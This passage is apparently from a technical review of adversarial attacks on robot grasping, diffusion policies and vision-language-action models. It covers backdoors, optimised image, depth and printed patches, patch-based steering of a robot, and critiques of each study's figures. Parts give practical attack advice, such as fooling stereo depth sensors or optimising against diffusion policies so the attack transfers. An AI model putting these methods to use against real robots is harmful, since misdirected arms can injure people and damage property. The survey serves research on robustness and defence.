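Li, Gao and Chong, from the same research group, show how manipulating scores could cause harm. In *Shortcut-enhanced Multimodal Backdoor Attack in Vision-guided Robot Grasping*, they hide a backdoor in a grasp network, so that a trigger in the scene changes the scores and makes the robot grasp objects in the wrong order.

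### Adding depth to the patch

QFAAP alters only colour. Li and colleagues' experiments include GG-CNN, which normally reads depth but which they modified to take colour images. Many grasp networks use both colour and depth, and Xie, Li and colleagues extended QFAAP to these in *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping* (2026). They place a colour patch and a depth patch at the same spot and optimise them together with the QFAAP loss.

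Xie and colleagues start the colour patch with uniform random values between 0 and 1. They draw the depth patch's starting values from a normal distribution centred on zero, because the networks' preprocessing centres depth on zero. They then clip the depth patch to the range from 0 to 1, which turns about half of its starting values into zeros and lets the patch represent depths on only one side of the average.

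The refinement stage has another problem. Grasp networks rely heavily on geometry, so the score responds more strongly to a change in depth than to an equal change in colour. With only one gradient step per frame, the depth patch could do nearly all the work while the colour patch hardly changed. Xie and colleagues measure this imbalance with the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{S_d}{S_{rgb}}, \qquad S_d = \|\nabla_{x'_d}\mathcal{L}_h\|_2, \qquad S_{rgb} = \tfrac{1}{3}\|\nabla_{x'_{rgb}}\mathcal{L}_h\|_2$$

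and multiply the colour gradient by $\rho$. The factor of one third is there because a colour image has three channels and a depth image has one. They also allow larger depth changes at greater distances, where the sensor is noisier:

$$\epsilon'(d) = \epsilon\left(1 + \lambda\,\frac{d - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}\right)$$

The group tested each addition separately on three networks. The figures below are the percentage of patch pixels that each network scored above 0.5, without and with each addition.

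| Network | Different starting values | Balanced gradients | Limit that grows with distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GG-CNN2 | 96.3 → 94.9 | 90.6 → 93.1 | 87.5 → 90.3 |
| GR-ConvNet | 93.4 → 94.4 | 91.5 → 93.0 | 88.2 → 89.5 |
| FCG-Net | 89.6 → 92.4 | 88.4 → 85.3 | 89.2 → 85.9 |

Each addition helped two networks and hurt one. Xie and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the networks' original designs, since GG-CNN2 was built for depth and FCG-Net for colour. That explanation is doubtful for the distance-dependent limit. The paper's main results repeat the final figures and running times for GR-ConvNet and FCG-Net, but with the two names swapped. If the main results are correct, the limit hurt GR-ConvNet, which was designed for both colour and depth.

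It is also unclear how balancing the gradients could have any effect. The paper doesn't state the balanced update, but if it uses the same sign function as QFAAP, multiplying a gradient by a positive number doesn't change the update, because the sign stays the same. Raising the limit shouldn't matter either, because one step of 0.008 is well within a limit of 0.031. Either the program uses a different update, or the small differences in the table come from variation between runs.

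In each robot trial, a hand approached the robot's target, moved away and approached again. A trial succeeded if the robot turned away, came back and turned away again, which happened in 21 of 25 trials with the unrefined patches and 23 of 25 with the refined ones. There were no trials without a patch or with only the colour patch, so these results can't show whether adding depth made people safer.

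### Why ink does not change depth

Both methods edit the image after the camera has captured it. Li and colleagues point out that their patch never has to be printed, so they did not train it to withstand changes in lighting or viewing angle. A printed colour patch would need that training, and ordinary ink could not reproduce a depth patch.

The RealSense D435 camera in both sets of experiments measures depth by stereo. It finds the same spot in two infrared images taken side by side, then calculates the distance from how far the spot shifts between them:

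$$z = \frac{f\,b}{s}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $b$ the distance between the two cameras and $s$ the shift in pixels. Printing a red square on a box changes neither the box's position nor this shift, so the measured depth stays the same. A printed pattern may even help the camera by making it easier to match spots between the two images.

A physical attack on depth therefore has to add real geometry, as the sphere does, or use a surface that the sensor misreads. Shiny and transparent materials often produce gaps or false distances. A pattern of fine, identical stripes could make a stereo camera match one stripe with its neighbour. If the camera's two lenses are 5 centimetres apart and the focal length is 450 pixels, a surface half a metre away shifts by 45 pixels between the two images. A measured shift of 44 pixels would place the surface 11 millimetres too far away. An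 attacker would need a model of the sensor as well as the network to exploit such errors, because the network's gradients show only which depth values would do damage.

Real geometry is more predictable but coarse. With the same camera, one pixel covers about 1.1 millimetres of a surface half a metre away. A depth patch optimised pixel by pixel would therefore consist of millimetre-wide bumps and pits. The camera would blur them, and they would line up with different pixels as soon as the robot moved. By contrast, a sphere 5 millimetres across would span four or five pixels and look much the same from every side.

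Attaching a relief to the object could also change how the fingers grip it. Placing the extra shape beside the object avoids this, as long as the gripper doesn't hit it.

### Moving, adding and removing points

A 6-DoF grasp detector often takes a point cloud as input, so an attacker could try to move, add or remove points. In 2025, Wang and colleagues described work on adversarial attacks in robotic grasping as relatively limited, and direct attacks on the point clouds used by detectors such as GraspNet or AnyGrasp remain hard to find. The results for PointNetGPD and Contact-GraspNet come from deforming the objects themselves, which also changes how the fingers contact them.

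Attacks on point-cloud classifiers, which identify an object from its points, have a longer history. In *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, Tan and Kotthaus (2023) fooled popular networks almost every time by shifting a single point. Many of these networks combine points by keeping only the largest value of each feature, so one extreme point can dominate the result.

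A grasp detector is probably harder to fool by changing one point than a classifier is. Any wrong label counts as a success against a classifier, but a detector may score hundreds of gripper poses, and the attacker has to make a bad one score highest. PointNetGPD scores each proposed grasp using only the points near it, so a change elsewhere on the object would not affect that grasp's score. This could also help an attacker, because a change near one bad grasp could raise its score without affecting the rest. Nobody appears to have measured how many points this would take.

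Early attacks on classifiers were also hard to realise physically. *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models* (2020) reports that earlier methods that added or altered points failed against trivial defences and did not produce meaningful objects, let alone manufacturable ones. A shifted point often lies off the surface, and a program can delete it because it has no close neighbours. The paper instead presents a white-box attack on the classifier PointNet++ that generates complete three-dimensional objects.

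An attacker in a real workspace can't edit points one at a time. Adding an object creates a cluster of new points and hides some of those behind it, while a transparent or shiny cover removes or scatters points. The camera also samples different points on the surface whenever it moves, so a point that an attack relies on may be missing from the next frame. To attack a 6-DoF detector physically, an attacker would have to optimise the added object's shape and position over many simulated viewpoints, then check that the robot picks a worse grasp on an unchanged object.

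## Attacks on diffusion and other imitation-learned policies

A policy learned from demonstrations usually has no grasp score to manipulate, so attackers try to make the robot move incorrectly. Chen, Xue and Chen (2024) attacked diffusion policies in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) compared diffusion with four other imitation-learning methods in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* Both groups worked entirely in simulation and left the objects unchanged, so the attacks caused the extra failures by changing the robot's actions, not by making objects harder to hold.

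### Attacking a single denoising step

A classifier turns an image into a label in one pass, so an attacker can backpropagate gradients directly to the pixels. With a diffusion policy, the attacker has to backpropagate through every denoising step, and the resulting action also depends on the random starting noise.

Chen and colleagues avoid the chain by attacking the network that estimates the noise:

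1. Take an action sequence $A^*$ that suits the current scene, either from the policy itself or from a demonstration.
2. Add known noise $\epsilon_k$ to it, for a randomly chosen denoising step $k$.
3. Run the network once on the noisy sequence and the perturbed image.
4. Adjust the pixels to increase the error in the network's noise estimate, then repeat with new noise.

Written as an optimisation, with $I$ as the image and $\sigma$ as the limit on each pixel's change, this is

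$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \sigma}\; \mathbb{E}_{k}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(I+\delta,\; A^*+\epsilon_k,\; k) - \epsilon_k\big\|^2$$

For a targeted attack, they replace $A^*$ with the movement they want and minimise the error instead, so that denoising leads towards that movement. In their target, every action coordinate was 1 on the policy's normalised scale.

They compared this loss with gradients through the full chain on Lift, a task in which the arm picks up a small cube. All attacks used 50 gradient steps and a limit of 3% of the pixel range. Without an attack, the policy succeeded every time.

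| Attack on Lift | Computing time | Success, untargeted | Success, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full denoising chain | about 70 s | 100% | 52% |
| Chain shortened to 8 steps | about 6 s | 90% | 24% |
| Noise estimate only | 1.3 to 1.8 s | 62% | 2% |

The shortcut was faster and more damaging here. On Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target area, it was faster but no more damaging, since all three targeted attacks lowered the score to 0.11.

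Targeted attacks are usually harder, but here they did more damage because Chen and colleagues measured whether the task failed, not whether the arm carried out the target movement. A steady push in one direction may also do more harm than errors that partly cancel each other out.

### What altered pixels did

The global attacks slightly change every pixel of every camera view. In the online form, the attacker computes a new perturbation for each decision, which takes a second or two. A simulated robot can wait that long, but a real arm would have moved by then. The offline form avoids this delay by computing one perturbation in advance from the training data and adding it to every frame.

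Chen and colleagues attacked policies that the *Diffusion Policy* group released, some with a transformer as the denoising network and some with a convolutional one. The table gives success rates over 50 rollouts for untargeted attacks, except for Push-T, where the score is the share of the target area covered. Each cell lists the transformer's result first and the convolutional network's second.

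| Task | No attack | Random noise | One fixed perturbation | New perturbation each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 100 / 100% | 100 / 100% | 80 / 100% | 62 / 100% |
| Move a can between bins | 92 / 98% | 88 / 100% | 10 / 0% | 2 / 2% |
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 92 / 94% | 82 / 94% | 4 / 62% | 0 / 38% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 86 / 88% | 84 / 84% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 4% |
| Assemble a stand and hang a tool | 86 / 80% | 82 / 72% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% |
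| Push-T | 75 / 83% | 66 / 87% | 39 / 73% | 19 / 48% |

Random noise of the same size did little, so most of the damage comes from the optimisation. Lift was the most resistant task, probably because a gripper can pick up a cube when slightly off centre, whereas a nut has to line up with its peg.

The attack seems to work mainly by corrupting the output of the image encoder, which condenses each camera image into a list of numbers for the denoising steps. On Can, where the attack succeeded, it changed these numbers far more than random noise did. On Lift with the convolutional network, where it failed, the change was much smaller. This comparison covers only two policies.

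### A patch on the simulated table

For the patch attack, Chen and colleagues pasted a square covering about 4% of the image into training images and optimised it with the same noise-estimate loss. They varied its position, rotated it by up to 45 degrees and sheared it, but kept its size fixed. They then put the finished patch on a thin box, six centimetres square, and placed the box at random on the simulated table. The simulator rendered it from every camera, including views not used in the optimisation.

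The paper calls these patches physical, but they were rendered in a simulator, not printed. Rendering them does test whether a pattern still works as the perspective changes, which pasting it into the image would not.

| Task and denoising network | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can, convolutional | 98% | 90% | 16% |
| Can, transformer | 92% | 94% | 44% |
| Lift, convolutional | 100% | 100% | 100% |
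| Lift, transformer | 100% | 90% | 82% |
| Square, convolutional | 94% | 80% | 72% |
| Square, transformer | 92% | 54% | 34% |
| Tool hang, convolutional | 80% | 56% | 48% |
| Tool hang, transformer | 86% | 12% | 2% |

Averaged over the eight policies, success fell from 93% to 72% with a random patch and to 50% with an optimised one, so the random patch caused about half the loss. Most of the additional loss came from the two Can policies. With 50 rollouts per figure, these were the only policies for which the optimised patch clearly reduced success more than a random one. On Tool hang, the transformer policy nearly always failed with any patch on the table, which would have looked like the attack's greatest success without the random patch as a control.

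### Five ways to imitate the same task

Kalra and colleagues added one fixed perturbation per policy, limited to about 6% of the pixel range, to every frame from the front and wrist cameras. They compared five imitation-learning methods. Plain behaviour cloning outputs one action directly. LSTM-GMM adds a memory and a mixture of several likely actions, and VQ-BET represents actions as discrete codes that a transformer predicts. Implicit behaviour cloning (IBC) learns to score actions, then draws 1,024 candidates, keeps those that score well, adds noise and scores them again. The fifth is the convolutional diffusion policy.

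| Method | Lift | Can | Square | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 94 → 0% | 80 → 0% | 20 → 0% | 65 → 10% |
| LSTM-GMM | 98 → 0% | 10 → 0% | 82 → 0% | 69 → 9% |
| VQ-BET | 100 → 0% | 96 → 0% | 59 → 0% | 62 → 8% |
| IBC | 77 → 71% | 7 → 0% | 3 → 0% | 72 → 57% |
| Diffusion policy | 100 → 0% | 100 → 0% | 99 → 0% | 89 → 25% |

IBC was the least affected on Lift and Push-T. It rarely succeeded at the other two tasks even without an attack, so those results don't measure its robustness.

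Even IBC's Push-T result is doubtful. The paper's main results give IBC a score of 57% under attack, but in the transfer experiments its own perturbation lowered the score to 14%, and perturbations computed for the other four methods lowered it to between 24% and 47%. An attack with full access to a model should do at least as well as one borrowed from another model, so the 57% probably reflects a poorly optimised attack rather than a robust policy. The paper also gives two different scores for LSTM-GMM on Can without an attack, 10% in one place and 100% in another.

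### Transfer between methods, encoders and tasks

The transfer experiments give the diffusion policy a better claim to robustness. Perturbations that Kalra and colleagues computed for other methods often had little effect on it:

| Task | Random noise | Perturbation computed for the diffusion policy | Perturbations computed for the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Can | 100% | 0% | 42 to 100% |
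| Square | 98% | 0% | 94 to 98% |
| Push-T | 82% | 14% | 61 to 80% |

Transfer in the opposite direction worked better. On the Can task, the diffusion policy's perturbation lowered the success rate of plain behaviour cloning to 2%, compared with 62% under random noise, and that of LSTM-GMM to 24%, compared with 94%. An attacker who doesn't know which method a robot uses would therefore do well to optimise against a diffusion policy.

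Something other than denoising may have blocked the transferred perturbations. All five methods used a ResNet-18 image encoder, but each trained its own copy, and the copies may have learned different features. The actions also differed on the robot-arm tasks, where the diffusion policy commands absolute hand positions and the other methods command movements relative to the current position. A one-centimetre bias in an absolute command puts the hand one centimetre off, but in relative commands the error can grow by a centimetre at every step.

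Changing the encoder sometimes weakened the attack. Kalra and colleagues applied perturbations computed with ResNet-18 to policies using the larger ResNet-50. The diffusion policy still lifted the cube every time, but its success on Can fell from 88% to 30%. VQ-BET stayed at 70% on Can, contrary to the paper's claim that every ResNet-50 policy was highly vulnerable on that task.

Perturbations also partly transferred between tasks. Those computed on Lift reduced success on Can by 45% for the diffusion policy and 40% for LSTM-GMM, but not at all for VQ-BET. On Square, they reduced success by 6.6% for the diffusion policy, 38.9% for LSTM-GMM and 11.4% for VQ-BET.

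Kalra and colleagues also describe a defence, randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to 100 copies of the image and averages the resulting actions:

$$\tilde\pi(s) \approx \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\pi(s+\varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Smoothing used $\sigma = 0.1$ for Lift and 0.05 for Push-T. The paper's main results include no success rates with smoothing, so its benefit is unclear. Averaging could also blend two good movements into a bad one, which is the problem diffusion policies were designed to avoid. Smoothing also needs 100 times as much computation, a serious drawback for a policy that already runs many denoising steps.

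### How errors grow, and when replanning corrects them

Suppose an attack shifts the hand two centimetres to one side. The next image shows the mug from a position that no demonstration covered, the policy predicts a slightly worse action, and the hand moves further from anything in the training data. *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes one remedy, DAgger, which keeps collecting expert data during training to give the policy examples of how to recover from states it would otherwise not have learned about.

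A simple model shows how much depends on recovery. Let $e_t$ be the hand's position error at step $t$ and $b$ the extra error that the attack adds each time:

$$e_{t+1} = \rho\, e_t + b$$

The factor $\rho$ combines the policy's reactions with the physics of the task. With $b = 1$ millimetre and $\rho = 0.8$, the policy corrects a fifth of the error at each step, and the error never exceeds 5 millimetres. With the same $b$, the error after 50 steps is 50 millimetres if $\rho = 1$ and about 209 millimetres if $\rho = 1.05$.

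A printed patch stays in view, so it can keep adding error in every image. A policy that would recover from a single nudge may still settle a few millimetres off target, which is harmless when lifting a cube but not when fitting a nut on a peg. If the arm covers the patch or the wrist camera turns away, $b$ drops to zero and the policy can recover, unless it has already gone too far off course.

The diffusion policies that Kalra and colleagues tested predict chunks of 16 actions and execute 8 before using a new image. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) shows that sufficiently long chunks limit the growth of errors if the physical system is stable on its own. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) finds that imitation can fail badly even in stable systems, and that chunking and diffusion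 models may avoid the worst cases. Both papers study errors that the policy makes without an attacker. If an attacker corrupts an image, the robot executes eight actions based on it before the policy can correct them. Replanning more often would help only if the new images were clean or the policy had learned to recover.

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added small errors to a policy's actions to test whether it recovered. The policy either carried on with its planned chunk or replanned after the error. Neither reliably made the error shrink, and replanning rarely turned a growing error into a clearly shrinking one. Goyal recommends training policies on disturbances because ordinary imitation doesn't reliably teach them to recover.

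### Closed-loop control for the attacker

Feedback can also help the attacker. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) optimised four patches for each diffusion policy, with each patch pushing the predicted movement in one direction. A human operator switched between the patches with a keyboard to steer the robot to a target that the policy had never learned to reach. Four researchers acted as operators and succeeded in all 40 trials on each of four tasks: Push-T, a simulated drone delivery, and navigation in simulation and with a real wheeled robot.

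In simulated navigation with the standard 100-step sampler, individual patches shifted the predicted movement in the intended direction for only 66% of images, compared with about 50% by chance. The operators still succeeded because they could see where the robot was going and correct its course. When Yin and colleagues held one patch in place on Push-T, the robot drifted further and further to the side over 150 steps.

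A printed patch cannot change in response to the robot, so it resembles the patch that stayed on. It may well push a robot off course, but using it to steer the robot to a chosen place would be much harder.

### Whether randomness protects a diffusion policy

Kalra and colleagues suggest that random sampling makes both IBC and diffusion policies more robust. For diffusion, their evidence is mainly the Push-T score of 25%, compared with 8 to 10% for the three methods that predict actions directly. On the other three tasks, the diffusion policy fell from 99 or 100% to zero. They also note that a fixed perturbation can shift every denoising step in the same way.

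Yin and colleagues tested this more directly on Push-T. The sideways push was about the same with 3 denoising steps (140 pixels) as with 20 (152 pixels). Optimising a patch over many starting noises made a negligible difference, though it should have helped noticeably if the random start protected the policy. Patches also pushed in the intended direction 98.5% of the time with a 100-step sampler that adds fresh noise as it goes, and 99% of the time with a short sampler that doesn't.

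The random starting noise in a diffusion policy can determine whether the arm passes an obstacle on the left or the right, but the policy uses the image to locate objects such as a mug. If an attack corrupts the encoded image, every random start leads to a movement based on the same wrong information.

Randomness does make some attacks harder to compute. On Lift, an untargeted attack through the full chain took Chen and colleagues 70 seconds, and the policy still succeeded every time. Testing only that attack could have made the policy look robust. Their 3% perturbations also never stopped the convolutional policy from lifting the cube, but Kalra and colleagues cut the success rate of a convolutional policy from the same public release to zero with a limit of about 6%. The larger limit probably explains much of the difference, though the two groups also optimised their perturbations differently.

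### From the camera image to the workspace

Yin and colleagues used a real robot for one task but added the patches to its camera stream digitally. Each patch covered a quarter of the image at a fixed position, whereas a printed sheet would move across the image as the robot moved. Tests of printed patterns on a real arm running a stand-alone diffusion policy are hard to find, but *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), a study of five policies, reports that printed patches disrupted a real robot.

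*Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) puts a three-dimensional object in the workspace instead of a flat patch. Its policy learned by reinforcement learning rather than from demonstrations, but it used a wrist camera, as many imitation-learned policies do. A flat patch seen 60 degrees from straight on takes up half the image area it would if seen straight on, and at 80 degrees about a sixth, whereas a bottle looks roughly the same size from every side.

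In one attack, researchers optimised the colours of a mustard bottle so that a simulated gripper would reach for it instead of a can of tomato soup. They started with distant views, because only coarse patterns are visible from far away, and then used closer views to refine the details. They report that the texture also works on other models and in the real world.

Lee and colleagues also collected their training images differently from Chen and colleagues, who optimised their patch on images from successful demonstrations. Once such a patch starts to work, the robot reaches positions that those images don't show, and the patch may stop working there. Lee and colleagues ran the policy for ten steps at a time with the current texture on the bottle and optimised the texture on the resulting views, so it also had to work after the gripper had begun to go the wrong way.

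## Printed patches against vision-language-action models

A VLA receives its images from ordinary colour cameras, so an attacker can try to disrupt it with a sheet of printed paper. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic study of such patches and attacked OpenVLA in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. They are not the similarly named group behind AdvGrasp. As with the attacks on diffusion policies, any extra failures come from wrong actions.

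### Attacks on OpenVLA's action tokens

Three of OpenVLA's seven action tokens set the change in the hand's position, three set the change in its rotation and one controls the gripper. Each movement token stands for one of 256 equal bins between the smallest and largest allowed movement. Neighbouring bins are only about 0.007 apart on the action scale. A patch trained only to make the correct tokens less likely, as in an attack on an ordinary classifier, could therefore make every token wrong by one bin and barely change where the arm goes.

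Wang and colleagues therefore designed losses that take the size and direction of the error into account. Their untargeted action discrepancy attack (UADA) pushes each movement towards the end of its range that is farthest from the correct value:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UADA}} = \sum_i \Big(\sum_{b=1}^{256} p_{i,b}\,v_b \;-\; y_i^{\text{far}}\Big)^2$$

Here $p_{i,b}$ is the probability that the model gives to bin $b$ for movement $i$, $v_b$ is the bin's position on a scale from 0 to 1, and $y_i^{\text{far}}$ is the end of that scale farther from the correct movement. The inner sum is the probability-weighted average of the bin positions, which changes smoothly as the patch's colours change, whereas the top-ranked bin would change abruptly. For example, if the hand should move slightly left, the attack pushes it as far right as possible.

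A second loss treats the three position changes as one direction in space. With $y$ for the correct movement and $\hat y$ for the movement under attack, the attacker minimises

$$\alpha\,\frac{\hat y\cdot y}{\|\hat y\|\,\|y\|} + \beta\,\frac{1}{\|\hat y - y\|}$$

which turns the hand away from its proper direction and widens the gap between the two movements. The targeted attack instead raises the probability of a token that the attacker chooses. The group set the target to 0, and in the trajectories they plotted, the arm moved less along the attacked axis.

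They optimised one set of patches on LIBERO-Long demonstrations and another on BridgeData V2, a collection of 60,096 recordings of real robots. They tested both sets in the LIBERO simulator, although the paper calls the second setup "physical". The tests used four versions of OpenVLA, each fine-tuned for one of the four suites. The table gives the average success rate. In every row except the last, the attacks target the three position changes.

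| Patch | Optimised on LIBERO-Long | Optimised on real-robot recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Random noise | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct token made less likely | 0.5% | 21.2% |
| UADA | 0% | 0% |
| Direction of movement | 10.3% | 29.3% |
| Targeted | 0% | 13.4% |
| Targeted, gripper only | 12.6% | 11.4% |

Random noise lowered task success by about five percentage points, so nearly all the damage came from the optimised patterns. UADA clearly outperformed the simple attack on the correct token only when the patch was made from real recordings. With simulated data, the simple attack worked almost as well. Attacking the gripper alone made most tasks fail, presumably because a robot has to close and reopen its gripper to move anything.

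These success rates are a poor measure of how dangerous the movements were. A rollout also counted as a failure if it ran longer than the longest demonstration in the training data, so a patch that slowed the arm could score as well as one that made it swing wildly. For a finer measure, the group calculated the error in each predicted movement as a share of the largest possible error. On the first position axis, with patches from simulated data, this error averaged 21.0% for UADA and 14.1% for the simple attack, although both made more than 99% of rollouts fail.

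Wang and colleagues ran the physical test on a UR10e arm with a two-finger gripper and one fixed webcam. In 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects, the UADA patch had an attack success rate of just over 43%. In the introduction, they describe this figure as an increase in failures, but their results don't include the robot's failure rate without a patch or with a plain sheet of paper, so it is unclear how many of these trials would have failed anyway.

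### What changed after OpenVLA

OpenVLA was soon an easy target compared with newer models. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved fine-tuning method, raised its average success on LIBERO from 76.5% to 97.1% and replaced OpenVLA's action bins with continuous movements like those of π0. UniVLA plans with abstract actions learned partly from videos without robot commands, and CronusVLA uses several past camera frames.

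Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA-Hijack* that an attacker cannot compute UADA on UniVLA because the loss needs OpenVLA's bins. The attacker must instead optimise a patch on OpenVLA and hope that it transfers. In their experiments, a UADA patch that cut the average success of four OpenVLA models to 3% left UniVLA at 82% and CronusVLA at 87%. The patch exploited details of OpenVLA that the other models didn't share.

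### UPA-RFAS: disrupting image features

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, try to avoid this problem by attacking an earlier stage, the features that the model extracts from the image before it chooses an action. They call their method UPA-RFAS. For an image $x$ and the patched image $\tilde x$, with $z$ for the surrogate model's image features, it maximises

$$\|z(\tilde x)-z(x)\|_1 + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}} + \lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}}$$

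The first term measures how far the patch moves the features. The contrastive term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$, rewards a change in their direction. It grows when an image's patched features become less similar to its clean features than the patched features of other images in the batch are. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}$ increases the weight that the language model gives to the patch when processing the most influential words of the instruction. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}}$ makes the patch's features resemble those of words such as "put", "open" and "left", and differ from those of the actual instruction.

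Before each round of updates, the program adds faint noise to the image to counteract the patch, then improves the patch against the noisy image. Attacks computed on robustly trained image classifiers tend to transfer better, and this step imitates such a classifier without the need to retrain a VLA.

Lu and colleagues support the approach with a mathematical bound. If a matrix $A$ approximately converts the surrogate's features into those of the victim, a change $\Delta z$ in the first causes a change $\Delta g$ in the second of at least

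$$\|\Delta g\|_2 \ge \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\|_2 - \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the part that $A$ cannot explain and $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the most that $A$ can shrink any change. In their measurements a linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the victim's features, and the best-matching directions agreed almost perfectly. The bound, however, depends on the worst-matching direction. If $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is close to zero, the bound guarantees nothing, so the case for transfer rests on the experiments.

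The surrogates were again OpenVLA models, one fine-tuned on LIBERO-Long and one trained on real-robot recordings. The patch covered 5% of the image. The table gives average success over 400 simulated rollouts. "Best earlier patch" refers to the most damaging of the baselines adapted from the 2024 study.

| Victim | No patch | Best earlier patch, simulated data | UPA-RFAS, simulated data | Best earlier patch, real recordings | UPA-RFAS, real recordings |
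|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98.3% | 41.3% | 5.8% | 65.0% | 40.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97.0% | 60.8% | 43.5% | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 88.5% | 86.0% | 89.0% | 83.5% |

In tests on separate OpenVLA-OFT models, the patches' effect depended heavily on whether the test suite matched the data used to make them. On the Long suite, where the simulated patches came from, UPA-RFAS cut success from 94% to 3%, but the UADA patches had nearly the same effect. UPA-RFAS had its main advantage on the Object suite, where it cut success to 43%, while every earlier patch left it at 86% or higher.

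Transfer to π0 was weak. With simulated data, UPA-RFAS lowered success by six points, and its lead over the best earlier patch is small enough to be due to chance. But a version of UPA-RFAS optimised on another model did far more damage to π0 when *One Patch, Many Policies* placed the patch under the target object, so the weak transfer doesn't show that π0 is robust.

Lu and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using patches from real recordings against the separate OpenVLA-OFT models. Removing both feature terms raised task success from 61.5% to 85.8%, so those terms clearly matter. Removing the attention term, the semantic term or the added noise raised it by at most two points, which could easily be chance, so there is little evidence that those parts help. Oddly, limiting the semantic term to action words or direction words raised success to 71% and 75% respectively,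 so these versions weakened the attack more than removing the term entirely.

Lu and colleagues tried three tasks three times each on a real robot, and the robot failed every attempt with the patch, even when they moved the patch. The paper doesn't name the model that controlled the robot or describe how the group printed the patch, so this result is hard to compare with the earlier 43%.

### VLA-Hijack: imitating the robot's arm

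Wang and colleagues noticed that some of their optimised patches looked like the joints of a robot arm. They suspected that VLAs train on too few robots and camera positions and so become overly sensitive to the look of a robot's joints. Lu and colleagues regard these arm-like textures as overfitting and try to avoid them. Fu and colleagues instead build their attack around them, because a VLA has to locate its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement to an object.

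If the hand is at $h$ and the object at $g$, the robot needs to move by $g-h$. A model that mistook a patch at $p$ for the hand would plan to move by $g-p$ instead. The patch stays still while the arm moves, so the planned movement would never shrink to zero, and the arm would keep moving past the object. Moving the patch to the other side of the object should reverse the drift. That reversal would be stronger evidence for this explanation than a low success rate, which shows only that the task failed.

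The attack minimises two losses together. The suppression loss makes the features of the patched image unlike those of the clean image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} = \frac{\sum_j W_j \cos\big(z_j(\tilde x),\, z_j(x)\big)}{\sum_j W_j}$$

The sum runs over regions $j$ of the image. The weight $W_j$ ranges from 1 to 3 and is highest in the regions where the model's image encoder concentrates its attention, which often include the arm. The injection loss, with a weight of 0.2, makes the patch's features resemble those of a robot arm. Every five steps it switches between two references: words such as "robot", "arm" and "claw", and the average features of the real arm in the clean image.

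Fu and colleagues optimised a patch on the OpenVLA model for the Spatial suite and tested it on 12 models, one for each combination of three architectures and four suites. The table gives average success rates, calculated from their failure rates. The arm picture is an ordinary, unoptimised image of a robot arm.

| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA | CronusVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 95% | 92% |
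| Random noise | 68% | 93% | 90% |
| Arm picture | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| UADA | 3% | 82% | 87% |
| VLA-Hijack | 0% | 26% | 79% |

The arm picture is the most direct evidence for the group's explanation, but it supports that explanation only for OpenVLA. On UniVLA and CronusVLA, the picture had about as little effect as random noise. VLA-Hijack transferred well to UniVLA on three of the four suites, but CronusVLA still completed most of its tasks. CronusVLA also kept a success rate of at least 75% on every suite against patches the group optimised on UniVLA. Its use of past frames may help it resist the patches, but the experiments don't test this.

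Without the suppression loss, the attack was little more effective than the baselines. That loss changes features across the whole image, not just on the arm, so it is similar to the feature terms that mattered most in UPA-RFAS. Much of the transfer in both methods may therefore come from general disruption of the image features. Fu and colleagues found that removing either reference for the injection loss weakened the attack, but they did not try replacing the arm with another object, such as a mug. If a mug-like patch transferred equally well, how the model locates the robot's arm would not explain the transfer.

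When the patches came from real-robot recordings, VLA-Hijack did about as well as before, cutting task success to 0%, 27% and 82% on the three architectures. The comparison with UADA is less reliable. Wang and colleagues had reported 0% task success under such patches on all four OpenVLA models, but in Fu and colleagues' rerun the average was 64%, close to the 68% under random noise. Fu and colleagues don't explain the difference, which could come from where they pasted the patch or how long they optimised it. VLA-Hijack's published lead of more than 42 percentage points over earlier methods depends on these weak rerun results. All its tests took place in the LIBERO simulator, with no printed patch.

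### Fixed in the image or fixed in the workspace

In all three studies, the simulated tests paste the patch over the camera image:

$$\tilde x = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot\delta$$

The mask $M$ marks the pixels that the patch $\delta$ replaces, and at test time these are the same pixels in every frame. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) also describes a patch inserted into a fixed region of the image. This is a reasonable approximation for a camera on a tripod, because a sheet taped to the table also stays at the same pixels. The 2024 robot test used a fixed webcam, so the approximation was reasonable there.

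When the robot's hand moves, objects on the table or wall shift across the wrist camera's image. Only something that moves with the camera, such as a sticker on the gripper or a film over the lens, can stay at the same pixels. *When Alignment Fails* considers patches attached to the robot's arm or hand, but putting a sticker on the gripper requires access to the robot itself, and the sticker would still move across the image of any fixed camera.

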